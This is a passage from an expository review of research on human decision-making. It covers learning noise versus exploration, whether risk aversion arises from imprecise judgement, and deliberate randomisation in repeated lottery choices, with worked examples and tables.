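This is the Kalman filter's update with a learning rate, α, in place of the gain, plus noise in the update, ε. Most models leave ε out, which amounts to assuming that people learn without error. Any choice of the machine with the lower calculated value then has to come from the softmax temperature, so it looks like exploration. If learning is noisy, the person may have picked the machine they thought was better.

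Randomness in a choice disappears after that choice, but an error in learning remains in the estimate. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, half of the error remains after the next update and a quarter after the one following. A person with noisy learning will therefore tend to repeat a mistaken preference, which lets a model estimate the two kinds of noise separately. Other habits, such as repeating the last choice, also carry over between trials, so the model has to include them too.

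When researchers added learning noise to such a model, the noise accounted for most of the choices that had looked exploratory. Brain scans and pupil measurements supported this result. How much people's learning varied from trial to trial could be predicted from the widening of their pupils and from the response to rewards in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in adjusting behaviour. Limited precision in learning therefore appears to cause most of the variability in these tasks, much as noisy addition did with the tilted patterns.

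This is compatible with the horizon task, where most of the variability could come from imprecision and the increase when more choices remain could still have a purpose. It also means that a high temperature alone is weak evidence of exploration. *Expecting the unexpected* (2023), a review of how learning changes with age, makes a similar point. Temperature was one of the more consistent differences between age groups, but researchers can interpret it as exploration or noise, and sometimes cannot tell which is right.

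People also seem to adjust the noise in their choices separately from the noise in their learning. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023), people facing more unexpected uncertainty chose more variably but learned more precisely. A general loss of concentration should have made both choice and learning noisier, so this suggests that people have some control over how variably they choose. The result depends on the model separating the two kinds of noise correctly.

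Variability could be useful without being deliberate. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) found that moderate noise in the calculations of artificial neural networks helped the networks adapt to uncertain conditions. Noise in the brain might likewise help people discover better options, even if they did not increase it for that purpose.

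Of these manipulations, changing the number of remaining choices gives the strongest evidence of deliberate variability. Changing the reward on one side shows that errors depend on value, but imprecise comparison of the options predicts the same result. The horizon task varies the number of remaining choices, which changes how much a person can gain from information but not the displayed payouts. Ordinary inattention or motor slips would not be expected to make the first choice more variable when more choices remain.

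Two changes to the task would better distinguish exploration from inattention. People currently see the length of the game before the four dictated plays, so they may learn less carefully when they expect more chances later. Announcing the length only after those plays would rule this out. In another version, the computer could show what both machines paid after every choice. People with six choices left would still face a long game but would no longer need to try a machine to learn about it, so their extra variability should disappear if it is exploration.

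## Choosing between lotteries: dislike of risk or imprecise judgement

In the horizon task, people may pick the worse-looking machine to learn about it. When the prizes and odds of two lotteries are printed on the screen, there is nothing to learn, yet people still choose differently when the same pair comes up again. They also tend to turn down gambles that pay more on average than the safe alternative. Economists have usually treated the inconsistency as error and the caution as a dislike of risk. But errors can make people look more cautious than they are, and imprecise judgement may itself cause the caution.

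### Errors on a list of choices

Researchers often measure risk aversion with a list of about ten choices between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option improves down the list, so someone who makes no errors starts with the safe option and switches once. The more safe choices a person makes, the more risk-averse they appear.

Suppose someone truly prefers the safe option in 3 of 10 rows but answers at random 20 per cent of the time. Half of the random answers are safe, so this person averages 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4 safe choices. Someone who prefers the safe option in 7 rows averages 7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.6. Errors move the average towards five, so they exaggerate risk aversion on a list where people would switch early if they made no errors, and understate it on a list where they would switch late.

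Several earlier studies had found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more risk-averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people simply made more errors, on lists of choices where errors look like risk aversion. They gave adults from a random sample of the Danish population two such lists, about a year apart. On the first, the safe option paid 30 or 50 crowns with equal odds, and the risky one paid 5 crowns or a prize that rose from 60 to 220. Someone indifferent to risk would make two safe choices. On the second list, which had different prizes, the same person would make five.

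In a 2013 working paper on the experiment, Andersson and colleagues report that people with higher scores tended to make fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.07) and more on the second (0.11). The correlations also had opposite signs among the 905 people with usable answers on both lists. A real link between ability and risk aversion should not reverse when the prizes change. Random error could explain the reversal, but people who find the task hard may also prefer to switch near the middle of any list. That habit would also move the number of safe choices towards five, but it would produce a single switch, whereas random errors make people switch back and forth.

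The distinction matters for policy. If people with low scores avoid shares because they dislike risk, encouraging them to invest would go against their preferences. If they avoid shares by mistake, clearer financial products might help them.

In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) then fitted a model that estimates risk aversion and errors together. In the 2018 working paper, Andersson and colleagues combined both lists and let the error rate depend on ability, and the link between ability and risk aversion was no longer statistically significant. People with higher ability scores did make fewer random choices. But the link between risk aversion and personality traits such as agreeableness was almost the same whether or not the error rate could vary.

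The model is weaker evidence than the reversed correlations. Letting errors vary reduced the estimated link by only about a quarter, and the 95 per cent interval included effects larger than the original estimate. On the first list alone, the link remained significant with the more flexible model. A researcher therefore needs lists with early and late switching points as well as a model of errors.

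### One choice rate, two levels of risk aversion

Such models need a rule for turning preferences into choice probabilities, and a common one has an awkward flaw. Economists often describe the value of a prize x as

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where γ measures risk aversion. (At γ = 1, the formula becomes ln x.) A person with γ = 0 cares only about the average payout. In a random-utility model, such as the softmax rule, the person adds random noise to the expected utility of each option and chooses the higher total.

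We might expect a higher γ always to mean fewer gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that the standard random-utility models can violate this. Consider a choice between a certain $20 and an equal chance of $5 or $50. The middle column below uses a softmax temperature of 0.1:

| Risk aversion γ | Chooses the gamble, random utility | Chooses the gamble, random preference |
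|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 60% |
| 0.67 | 36% | 47% |
| 1 | 9% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 2% |
| 3 | 48% | under 1% |

A person who gambles about 35 per cent of the time could have a γ of either about 0.67 or about 2. Raising γ makes the gamble less attractive, but it also shrinks the differences in utility between all these sums. At a fixed temperature, the differences eventually become so small relative to the noise that the model predicts extremely cautious people will gamble almost half the time. This is related to the scale ambiguity of the softmax rule, except that here one parameter changes both the shape and the scale of the utility function.

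Other choices can help tell the two people apart. If the gamble paid $10 or $100, the person with a γ of 0.67 would almost always take it and the person with a γ of 2 would take it about half the time. But the model still fits poorly when people refuse nearly every gamble. At this temperature, no value of γ brings the probability of taking the first gamble below 9 per cent, so the estimate of γ for a very cautious person may be near 1.

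Random-preference models avoid the problem by putting the noise in γ. On each trial the person draws a new level of risk aversion, then chooses without error. In this example the two options are equally good when γ is about 0.635, so the person gambles whenever that trial's γ is lower. If the noise follows a logistic distribution,

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ·(0.635 − γ)))

where γ is now the person's typical risk aversion and τ measures how consistent they are. The last column of the table uses τ = 3. The probability falls steadily as γ rises, so each rate corresponds to one γ once τ is known.

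A random-preference model predicts that nobody will ever choose $20 over $22, because everyone who likes money prefers $22, whatever their γ. To allow for such choices, Andersson and colleagues added a small probability of choosing at random, which works like a lapse rate. The model also makes γ easier to estimate, but this doesn't show that people's tastes change from one trial to the next.

### Amounts that people grasp imprecisely

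Both kinds of model treat risk aversion and noise as separate traits. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, instead derive both from the way people represent numbers. They wanted to explain why people turn down favourable bets even when little money is at stake. The traditional explanation, that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is richer, fits small bets poorly because a few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if this effect were strong enough to make someone refuse small bets, that person would also have to refuse extremely favourable large ones.

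Their model applies the log-normal observer from the bean-bag studies to money. A person chooses between a certain amount, C, and a probability p of winning a larger amount, X. They can read both numbers perfectly well, but they judge the gamble by a rough sense of how large the amounts are. This sense works on a logarithmic scale, with noise of standard deviation σ:

m_X = ln X + noise

m_C = ln C + noise

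The person's prior over the logarithm of amounts has a standard deviation of σ0. As before, the weight on the measurement is w = σ0² / (σ0² + σ²). The person has no dislike of risk and takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X exceeds the estimate of C. This happens when

w·(m_X − m_C) > ln(1/p)

On average m_X − m_C equals ln(X/C), so the person takes the gamble half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/w)

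With a 58 per cent chance of winning, a gamble is fair if the prize is 1.72 times the certain amount. If w is 0.75, the person needs a prize 2.07 times the certain amount to accept it. The prior pulls the person's estimates of both amounts towards the same middle value, so the amounts seem closer together than they are. A prize 1.72 times the certain amount seems only about 1.5 times as large, so a fair gamble looks poor. The required ratio is the same for $5 as for $30, which explains why the caution persists when the stakes are small.

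To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 students at Columbia University several hundred choices each. The chance of winning was always 58 per cent, the certain amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was one to four times the certain amount. The awkward numbers discouraged people from doing exact arithmetic. Every pair came up several times in random order, so the researchers could measure how often each person took each gamble.

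As predicted, people's choices depended mainly on the ratio X/C. After a penalty for extra parameters, one curve for all the certain amounts described the pooled data better than six separate curves. The exception was the largest certain amount, where people responded less to an increase in the prize. The model also fitted much better than two random-utility models with the utility function above, and a random-preference model did no better.

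These comparisons are good evidence that the noise grows in proportion to the amounts, but they do not show that the dislike of risk is an illusion. Suppose someone judges amounts precisely but dislikes risk, with γ = 0.25. They also require a ratio of (1/0.58)^(1/0.75), or 2.07. If their choices are noisy on a logarithmic scale, they will take every gamble as often as the imprecise person does. The random-utility models that Khaw and colleagues tested add the same noise to a choice over $5 as to one over $30, so none of them describes this person.

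### Changing the noise

The two people should respond differently to noisier judgement. Suppose a distraction doubles the noise, σ. The imprecise person's weight on the measurement drops from 0.75 to 0.43, and the ratio they require rises from 2.07 to 3.56. The person who dislikes risk becomes less consistent but still requires 2.07 on average. If imprecision causes the caution, people whose choices are noisier should therefore be more cautious, whereas a dislike of risk need not be related to noise.

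Khaw and colleagues found this pattern. After they excluded one person whose choices did not fit the model, people who responded less to the ratio X/C were generally more risk-averse. The bias in the Danish lists is unlikely to explain this. Four of the nine ratios are too low for a risk-neutral person to choose the lottery, so answering at random 20 per cent of the time would add only 0.1 safe choices for every nine trials. For someone who already made mostly safe choices, random answers would reduce the apparent risk aversion.

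Khaw and colleagues also describe a 2018 replication in which Garcia and colleagues measured the noise separately by having people judge which of two groups of dots was larger. People who were less precise with dots chose less consistently between lotteries and were more risk-averse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation within the lottery task, because the dots involve no risk. However, imprecise people might dislike risk for some other reason, so it helps to change the noise within the same person.

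Experimenters have tried this by having people remember a list of letters or numbers while they choose. Several studies found that this made people more risk-averse, but one found mainly that choices became less consistent, and its increase in risk aversion was small and statistically insignificant. Khaw and colleagues question how that study measured risk aversion. The studies that found an effect need a similar check, because a distraction that only caused random errors would also look like greater caution on a list of choices where people should switch early. A real effect could fail to appear if people did not notice that their judgement had got worse, because they would keep giving the amounts a weight of 0.75 and the required ratio would stay at 2.07.

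Changing the range of amounts can also change the noise. Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that people's choices were more consistent when the amounts varied less from trial to trial. This suggests that the brain adjusts its precision to the range it expects. In an extension of the model by Khaw and colleagues, the noise shrinks in proportion to the width of the prior, which leaves w, and so the required ratio, unchanged. People should then become more consistent but stay equally cautious. If the noise stayed fixed, a narrower prior would make them more cautious.

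The brain recordings that Khaw and colleagues cite support the idea that people have only a rough sense of number, even when they see written numerals. The electrical response to a 3 is more like the response to a 4 than to a 5. These recordings concern numbers in general, and Khaw and colleagues did not record brain activity during their own lottery task.

### Imprecise odds

People's attitudes to risk depend on the odds as well as the amounts. Many people will pay more than $2.50 for a 10 per cent chance of $25, but less than $22.50 for a 90 per cent chance of the same prize. The pattern reverses for losses, so they avoid a small chance of losing but gamble when a loss is likely. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility, explains this partly by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large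 ones.

Noisy judgement can produce the same weights. Suppose a person represents the odds, p/(1−p), on a logarithmic scale, with a prior centred on even odds. When both the noise and the prior are narrow, Khaw and colleagues' formula for the perceived probability becomes

p^w / (p^w + (1−p)^w)

With w = 0.75, a person treats a 10 per cent chance as 16 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 84 per cent. If they judge the amounts exactly, they will value the two lotteries at about $4.03 and $20.97. They overvalue the unlikely prize and undervalue the likely one, although they are trying only to maximise their average winnings.

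The logarithmic scale is an assumption here. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, estimated the scale from data instead. They reanalysed experiments in which 86 people estimated the percentage of dots that were a given colour, and fitted a flexible prior and a flexible encoding function, like F in the work of Hahn and colleagues. Precision was highest near 0 and 100 per cent and lowest in between. Models with this flexibility fitted better than models with uniform precision, even after a heavy penalty for their extra parameters.

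Noise pushes estimates away from the values that people represent most precisely. For probabilities, these are the values near 0 and 100 per cent, so noise pushes small probabilities up and large ones down. A limited scale also pushes estimates inwards, since nobody can report less than 0 or more than 100 per cent. But on its own it would distort judgements most at the very ends, where people's distortions usually disappear.

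Tong and colleagues then changed the prior by showing people new displays whose percentages clustered around two values. The inferred prior shifted to match the clusters, while precision stayed highest at the ends of the scale. This selective change is better evidence for the model than a good fit, as it was in interval timing. Tong and colleagues also found the same pattern of precision in lottery prices and risky choices.

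They assumed throughout that people minimise squared error. When the noise is low, this assumption affects the inferred prior more than the inferred precision, by the theorem of Hahn and colleagues. The assumption matters more in lotteries, because misjudging a probability and having an unusual attitude to it can lead to the same price.

How cautious people appear may also depend on how the researcher asks. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) had people state what they would pay for a lottery. The size of the prize systematically affected how cautious people were, and could even make them risk-seeking. The paper's model of noisy judgement explains why the stakes should matter more when people state a price than when they choose between two options. A single, stable attitude to risk would not predict this difference.

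### Lotteries with the risk removed

A direct way to test whether people dislike risk is to remove it and keep everything else the same. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty, and the computer paid the contents of one box chosen at random. Each lottery had a riskless "mirror" with the same boxes. The mirror paid the average of all 100 boxes, in this case $22.50 for certain.

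Nobody who understands the mirror has a reason to value it at anything other than the average of its boxes. Yet the 184 people in the main experiment undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued mirrors with few, by roughly as much as they did with the lotteries. In other tasks, which combined gains with losses, a mirror with 50 boxes at −$10 and 50 at +$X paid (X − 10)/2. This is a gain whenever X is above 10, but people still demanded a larger X, as if they were averse to losses. People who made larger errors on the mirrors also showed the same patterns more strongly in the lotteries. Oprea concluded that these patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what the boxes are worth.

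Everyone in this debate accepts the patterns, which Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, describes as replicated in dozens and possibly hundreds of studies. The disagreement is about the mirrors. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* reanalyses the data and attributes the similarity between lottery and mirror valuations to the 75 per cent of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants gave very noisy answers and violated stochastic dominance 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies, for example by valuing a set of boxes below one that was plainly worse.

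Noise alone could create the pattern, for the same reason that it distorts a ten-row list. Suppose people choose between the boxes and a certain sum that rises from $0 to $25, and someone picks a switching point at random 20 per cent of the time. The random answers average $12.50. This person's answers will average $20.50 for the mirror worth $22.50 and $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50, even though all their other answers are correct. Someone who mistook a mirror for a lottery would also produce the pattern, but then it could reflect a real attitude to risk.

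These explanations call for different checks:

| Why the person misvalues the mirror | If the certain sums run up to $50 instead of $25 | If the screen shows what the mirror pays |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at random on some trials | Values rise | The error remains |
| Takes the mirror for a lottery | Values stay the same | The error disappears |
| Understands the rule but averages the boxes badly | Values stay the same | The error disappears |

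Explaining the rule again without giving the answer should help someone who mistook the mirror for a lottery but not someone who averages badly, so the experimenter could do this to tell the two apart.

The correlation between the two tasks is harder to dismiss as confusion, because it is about as strong among people who made no errors in training. It suggests that some of the same mistakes affect both tasks, but it does not measure how large those shared mistakes are. Suppose one person values a mirror worth $22.50 at $22 and the matching lottery at $18, while another values them at $21 and $17. The second person's error is $1 larger on both tasks, so the errors rise together, yet both people value the lottery $4 below the mirror.

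For an individual, the mirror can serve as a baseline, much as the games with one free choice do in the horizon task. If someone values the lottery at $19 and its mirror at $21, difficulty could account for $1.50 of the $3.50 shortfall and risk for the other $2. This assumes that the person finds the lottery and the mirror equally hard to value and puts the same effort into each. It also assumes that the $2 reflects a dislike of risk. It could instead reflect an imprecise sense of probability, which the mirror may not capture because it involves no chance.

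### What response times can add

If the noise in someone's judgements is symmetric, we can infer that they prefer the option they choose more often. But the noise may not be symmetric. Suppose that option A seems better than option B by 1 unit on 60 per cent of trials, and worse by 4 units on the other 40 per cent. The person usually chooses A, although B seems better by 1 unit on average.

In 2021, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can sometimes settle the question without any assumption about the shape of the noise. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In this example, the rarer choices of B would be faster, a sign that the choice rate may be misleading. If A instead seemed better by 2 units on 60 per cent of trials and worse by 1 unit on the rest, people would choose A just as often, but those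 choices would be the faster ones.

To state the rule exactly, let v be the momentary advantage of A over B. The person chooses A when v is positive and B when it is negative, and a larger gap in either direction always means a faster choice. Every response time t then corresponds to some gap z, and

P(A chosen by time t) = P(v ≥ z)

P(B chosen by time t) = P(v ≤ −z)

The average of v is the difference between these two probabilities, added up over all positive values of z. If the person is at least as likely to have chosen A as B by every time, and more likely over some range of times, the average must be positive, so A is preferred. The researcher can conclude this without knowing how gaps translate into seconds. When the rarer choice is sometimes faster, the data may not show which option is preferred. If A were better by 3 units on 60 per cent of trials and worse by 4 on the rest, the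 choices of B would be faster, but A would still be better on average.

The method depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. Someone who guesses quickly when bored will seem to have strong preferences in both directions, and someone who randomises on purpose may take no longer over close choices than over easy ones. Adding choices with an obvious answer would help, because if a person's errors on these were as fast as their correct responses, that would suggest guessing.

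Even when the link holds, response times show which option seems better to the person on average, which may not be the one that best serves their aims. The imprecise chooser in Khaw and colleagues' model doesn't dislike risk, but a fair gamble seems worse to them than the certain amount on most trials, and by a wider margin than it seems better on the rest. They would refuse the gamble more often and faster than they would accept it, as would someone who dislikes risk.

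## Different answers to the same question: deliberate randomisation

People may give different answers to the same question by accident, because they judge lotteries imprecisely, or on purpose. Repeating a question without telling people, as Drugowitsch and colleagues did with tilted patterns, cannot show whether the variation is accidental, but repeating it openly helps.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, each pair appeared several times among other questions, without warning. In a later part, the students answered the same question three times in a row, knowing it would be repeated. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen decision from the two parts, so students could not collect winnings from several lotteries. Nobody learned any results until the end,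 which rules out exploration as a reason for changing answers.

When the repeats were far apart, 90 per cent of people changed their answer to at least one question. When the repeats were in a row, 71 per cent still did, almost always on questions with no obvious winner:

| Kind of question | Example (each lottery has four equally likely payouts, in tokens) | Changed an answer, repeats in a row | Paid for a coin flip |
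|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery never pays less | 98, 98, 98, 98 or 103, 103, 103, 103 | 0% | 4% |
| One lottery clearly better | 23, 23, 30, 30 or 5, 5, 5, 31 | 6% | 8% |
| No obvious winner | 10, 10, 90, 90 or 32, 45, 45, 56 | 70% | 24% |

In the earlier part, people could give up a token worth 5 cents, once per question, to have the computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, and 29 per cent did so at least once.

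A softmax rule based on average payouts would not predict this pattern. The averages differ by 5 tokens in the table's first example and by 5.5 in its last, so the rule predicts slightly more inconsistency in the first. But when the repeats were in a row, nobody changed their answer in the first example, while 45 per cent did in the last. The kind of question still mattered after Agranov and Ortoleva allowed for each person's risk aversion.

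The changes are also hard to explain by shifting moods or a fresh misjudgement of the lotteries. On the questions with no obvious winner, people took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they do not seem to have judged the lotteries again. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random-utility model could still fit if it added new noise to every answer, even answers given seconds apart.

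Afterwards, the experimenters asked people why they had changed their answers. Two coders classified the replies, and they agreed on those of 52 people who had changed answers in the later part. Of these 52, 79 per cent said it was deliberate, 12 per cent said they had changed their mind, and nobody called it a mistake. Most of those who said it was deliberate mentioned hedging, diversifying or differences in risk. People can invent reasons after the event, but these reasons fit the quick repeat answers.

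Small stakes do not explain the result either. When 26 students answered one of the questions three times, with ten times as much money at stake, half of them changed their answer. In similar tests, 34 per cent of participants changed their answer about when to receive money, and 42 per cent about how to divide it among three people.

### Why a mixture might be better than either lottery

Someone who answers "A" twice and "B" once, knowing that one randomly chosen answer will count, has a two-thirds chance of playing lottery A and a one-third chance of playing B. Under expected utility, this mixture is worth the weighted average of the two lotteries, so it cannot be better than both. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina proposed that some people's preferences over lotteries are convex, meaning that these people can prefer a mixture to either of its parts. They would vary their answers to get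 the mixture they like best.

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea into a general theory in which a person considers every possible mixture of the available options and picks the best one. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a cautious version in which the person has several utility functions and is unsure which to use. Under each function, some certain sum is exactly as good as a given lottery, and the person values the lottery at the lowest of these sums.

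Suppose one function makes lottery A worth $10 and lottery C worth $6, and another makes A worth $6 and C worth $10. The cautious person values each lottery at $6. But a coin flip between them is worth a little under $8 under both functions, so the person prefers the coin flip.

This kind of hedging can affect choice frequencies. Suppose the person first chooses between A and a sure $7. They always take the $7, because mixing in any of A would lower the worst valuation. If the experimenter then adds C to the menu, they switch to an even mixture of A and C, which raises the probability of choosing A from zero to a half. In a random-utility model, adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that deliberate randomisation of the kind they describe necessarily leads to violations of this rule.

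The cautious theory also predicts that people who vary their answers tend to show the Allais paradox, in which people favour certainty more than expected utility allows. Agranov and Ortoleva found this link, but it was weak, with a correlation of 0.22 for questions repeated in a row.

### A taste for mixing that looks like error

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a different way to describe a taste for mixing. The person chooses the probabilities p(z) of the available options to maximise

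Σ [u(z)·p(z) − c(p(z))]

where u(z) is the utility of option z and c is a convex function that can reward the person for spreading their choices. A common choice is c(p) = T·p·ln p. The person then receives a bonus equal to T times the entropy of their choices, which is highest when they choose every option equally often.

With two options, let A be worth Δ more than B, and let p be the probability of choosing A. The person maximises

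p·Δ − T·[p·ln p + (1−p)·ln(1−p)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = T·ln(p/(1−p))

and therefore

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

This is exactly the softmax choice rule. The temperature, which usually measures how noisy a person's choices are, here measures how much they like to mix. Since the two accounts give the same probability for every Δ and T, no number of observed choices can tell them apart.

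The formula has other readings too. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the function c could represent the cost of taking care to implement the right choice. They also note that the same probabilities arise if the person's utilities receive random shocks from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. With a value gap of 2 and a temperature of 1, all four people in this table choose A 88 per cent of the time. They would place different values on having someone else settle the matter:

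| Why the person chooses A 88% of the time | Value of choosing freely | Value of always getting A | Value of a machine that picks A 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes mixing | 2.13 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Makes random errors | 1.76 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| Has tastes that change from moment to moment | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| Finds careful choice costly | 1.43 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

These figures assume that the person who likes mixing enjoys it just as much when a machine does it, that the shocks to taste average zero, and that choosing with even odds takes no care.

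With an entropy bonus, larger menus do not help tell deliberate randomisation from random utility, because the bonus gives the softmax rule for any number of options. Other bonuses can produce choices that no random-utility model allows, but the difference may be tiny. In an example by Fudenberg and colleagues with a logarithmic bonus and up to four options, the choice probabilities break one of the conditions for random utility by only 0.2 percentage points.

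### Letting people set the odds

Experimenters can offer people mixtures directly instead of inferring a taste for mixing from repeated answers. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, gave 144 students a slider with a different lottery at each end. As a person moved the slider, a pie chart showed the resulting chances of winning $2, $10 or $30. People who maximise expected utility should choose one end unless they are indifferent between the lotteries.

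Over 79 such questions, 136 of the 144 participants chose a mixture at least once, and mixtures made up 44.6 per cent of all choices. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, because 91 per cent of participants mixed at more than one rate of exchange between the two lotteries, and someone who maximises expected utility can be indifferent at only one.

For two of the sliders, Feldman and Rehbeck then had people choose three times in a row between the lotteries at either end. People who had put more weight on a lottery with the slider also tended to choose it more often, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.33. This suggests that some of the variation in ordinary repeated choices comes from people preferring a mixture. The correlations are modest, but three choices can only roughly match a slider with 101 positions.

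People may also have set the slider carelessly. Feldman and Rehbeck simulated people who set it at random. The settings of 141 of the 144 real people came closer to a single consistent preference than those of 95 per cent of the simulated people. This rules out completely random settings, but someone who aimed for one end and stopped short by varying amounts might also pass the test. Asking the same slider question twice would help, because someone who prefers a mixture should choose the same one both times.

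Paying for a coin flip is harder to explain by changing tastes. Under expected utility, whatever someone's tastes at that moment, one of the lotteries is at least as good as a flip between them, and choosing it does not cost a token. Some people may have chosen the coin by mistake. When one lottery never paid less than the other, 4 per cent still paid for the flip, which gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. The share was six times as high when neither lottery was obviously better.

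In *Flipping a coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) found similar evidence outside the laboratory, in data from the German clearinghouse for university admissions. Applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one ends up mattering. Agranov and Ortoleva report that a significant fraction of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings, even where they had no strategic reason to. Dwenger and colleagues find the pattern consistent with coin flipping, and in their experiments people often chose a lottery between two outcomes over either outcome for certain. The admissions data show that people randomise, or act as if they do, when the stakes are high, but confusion about the procedure is harder to rule out there than in the experiments.

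### People who mix in every task

If people have a taste for mixing, the same people should mix in different tasks. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 people make the same choice 20 times on one screen, knowing that only one of the 20 could count. Some choices were between a risky bet and a certain $15, and others were between two bets with the same prizes but different odds. People also played simple games against earlier participants, whose past moves they knew, and against others in the room. The researchers counted someone as mixing in a task if, on at least one question, they gave their most common answer fewer than 18 times out of 20.

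By this measure, 52 per cent of people mixed in all four kinds of task and 17 per cent in none. This consistency alone does not prove that people like mixing, because carelessness or a mistaken idea about chance could also lead someone to mix in every task. Agranov and colleagues therefore changed the task to test several explanations.

One possible mistake is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a bet that has just won is less likely to win next time. In the original experiment, each of the 20 choices had its own draw from a cage of numbered balls. When the researchers used a single draw for all 20, people mixed about as often, even though there was no sequence of draws to predict.

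This comparison also counts against two simple explanations based on hedging and regret. Someone who varies their bets can avoid being wrong on all 20 with a single draw, but with separate draws, each choice of the worse bet only makes them more likely to be wrong on that draw. A wish to limit the number of wrong bets would therefore explain mixing with a single draw but not with separate ones.

People might also mix their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to, since there seems to be little other reason to ask the same question 20 times. In an online version, the researchers added a sentence in bold red type asking people, as a favour, to make the same choice all 20 times. The request had no detectable effect, although similar requests had changed behaviour in all 11 tasks of an earlier study. This is good evidence that experimenter demand is not the main cause of mixing.

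Some of the mixing looks like a mistake. In one question, people chose between an 80 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of winning $25, and they got $5 if they lost. Those who mixed chose the better bet 15.5 times out of 20 on average, which lowers the expected payment from $21 to $18.30. Hedging between utility functions cannot explain this, because every utility function that increases with money ranks the 80 per cent chance higher.

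Another group answered one repetition at a time and learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted. In this group, 41 per cent of people mixed between a better and a worse bet, compared with 64 per cent in the original experiment. The share was still only 45 per cent when the same group then made all 20 choices at once. Mixing between the risky bet and the certain $15 did not fall significantly in either format. Many people who mixed in a worse bet had apparently not treated each choice as the one that might count, but this does not explain why people mixed between the risky bet and the certain $15.

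Agranov and colleagues conclude that a perturbed utility model fits the remaining behaviour reasonably well if people value mixing itself and not only the overall odds it produces. Under this model, people should take the risky bet more often when it is more likely to win. Those who mixed broke this rule in 2.67 of 15 comparisons on average, mostly between bets with similar odds. But the model doesn't explain why people would enjoy mixing.

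### Indecision, blame and error

People may randomise because they cannot decide. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people lists of choices in which one option stayed fixed and the other changed from row to row, and let them randomise in each row. Most people randomised in most questions, often over a very wide range of values. People who randomise only when exactly indifferent would do so in about one row, but someone who finds two options hard to compare might remain undecided even after one of them improves. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) therefore relates the evidence both to models of incomplete preferences, in which people cannot rank some pairs of options, and to alternatives to expected utility.

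In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, people who mixed took the risky bet 6.1 times out of 20 when its chance of winning was 55 per cent, and 9.8 times when it was 80 per cent. Complete indecision would give them no reason to take the bet more often when the odds improved, but partial indecision could still produce this pattern, since a person might lean towards an option without being sure of it.

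People may also randomise to avoid responsibility for a choice, which is how Dwenger and colleagues explain their results in a 2014 version of *Flipping a Coin*. Someone with this motive needs an outside device, whereas someone who wants to hedge can vary their own answers. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, only 10 to 12 per cent of those who deliberately varied their answers mentioned handing over the decision, so avoiding responsibility is unlikely to have been the main reason.

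People do not always endorse their inconsistent answers. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck hid a repeated question among 33 lottery choices. When people had answered it differently the second time, they usually treated this as a mistake and made the two answers match. Whether people endorse the inconsistency may depend on whether they know the question is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva found that 23 per cent of people changed their answers only when the repeats were far apart and unannounced, which fits ordinary noise better than deliberate randomisation.

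Recent studies disagree about how much of the variation is deliberate. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the inconsistent answers to repeated lottery questions and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained them. People randomised more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted. This would fit hedging between the reasons for each choice, but conflict could also make the comparison noisier.

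In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why people choose mixtures. Stochastic choice accounted for most of these choices, and convex or incomplete preferences for only a small proportion. This challenges the theories of Machina and of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, which rely on convex preferences.

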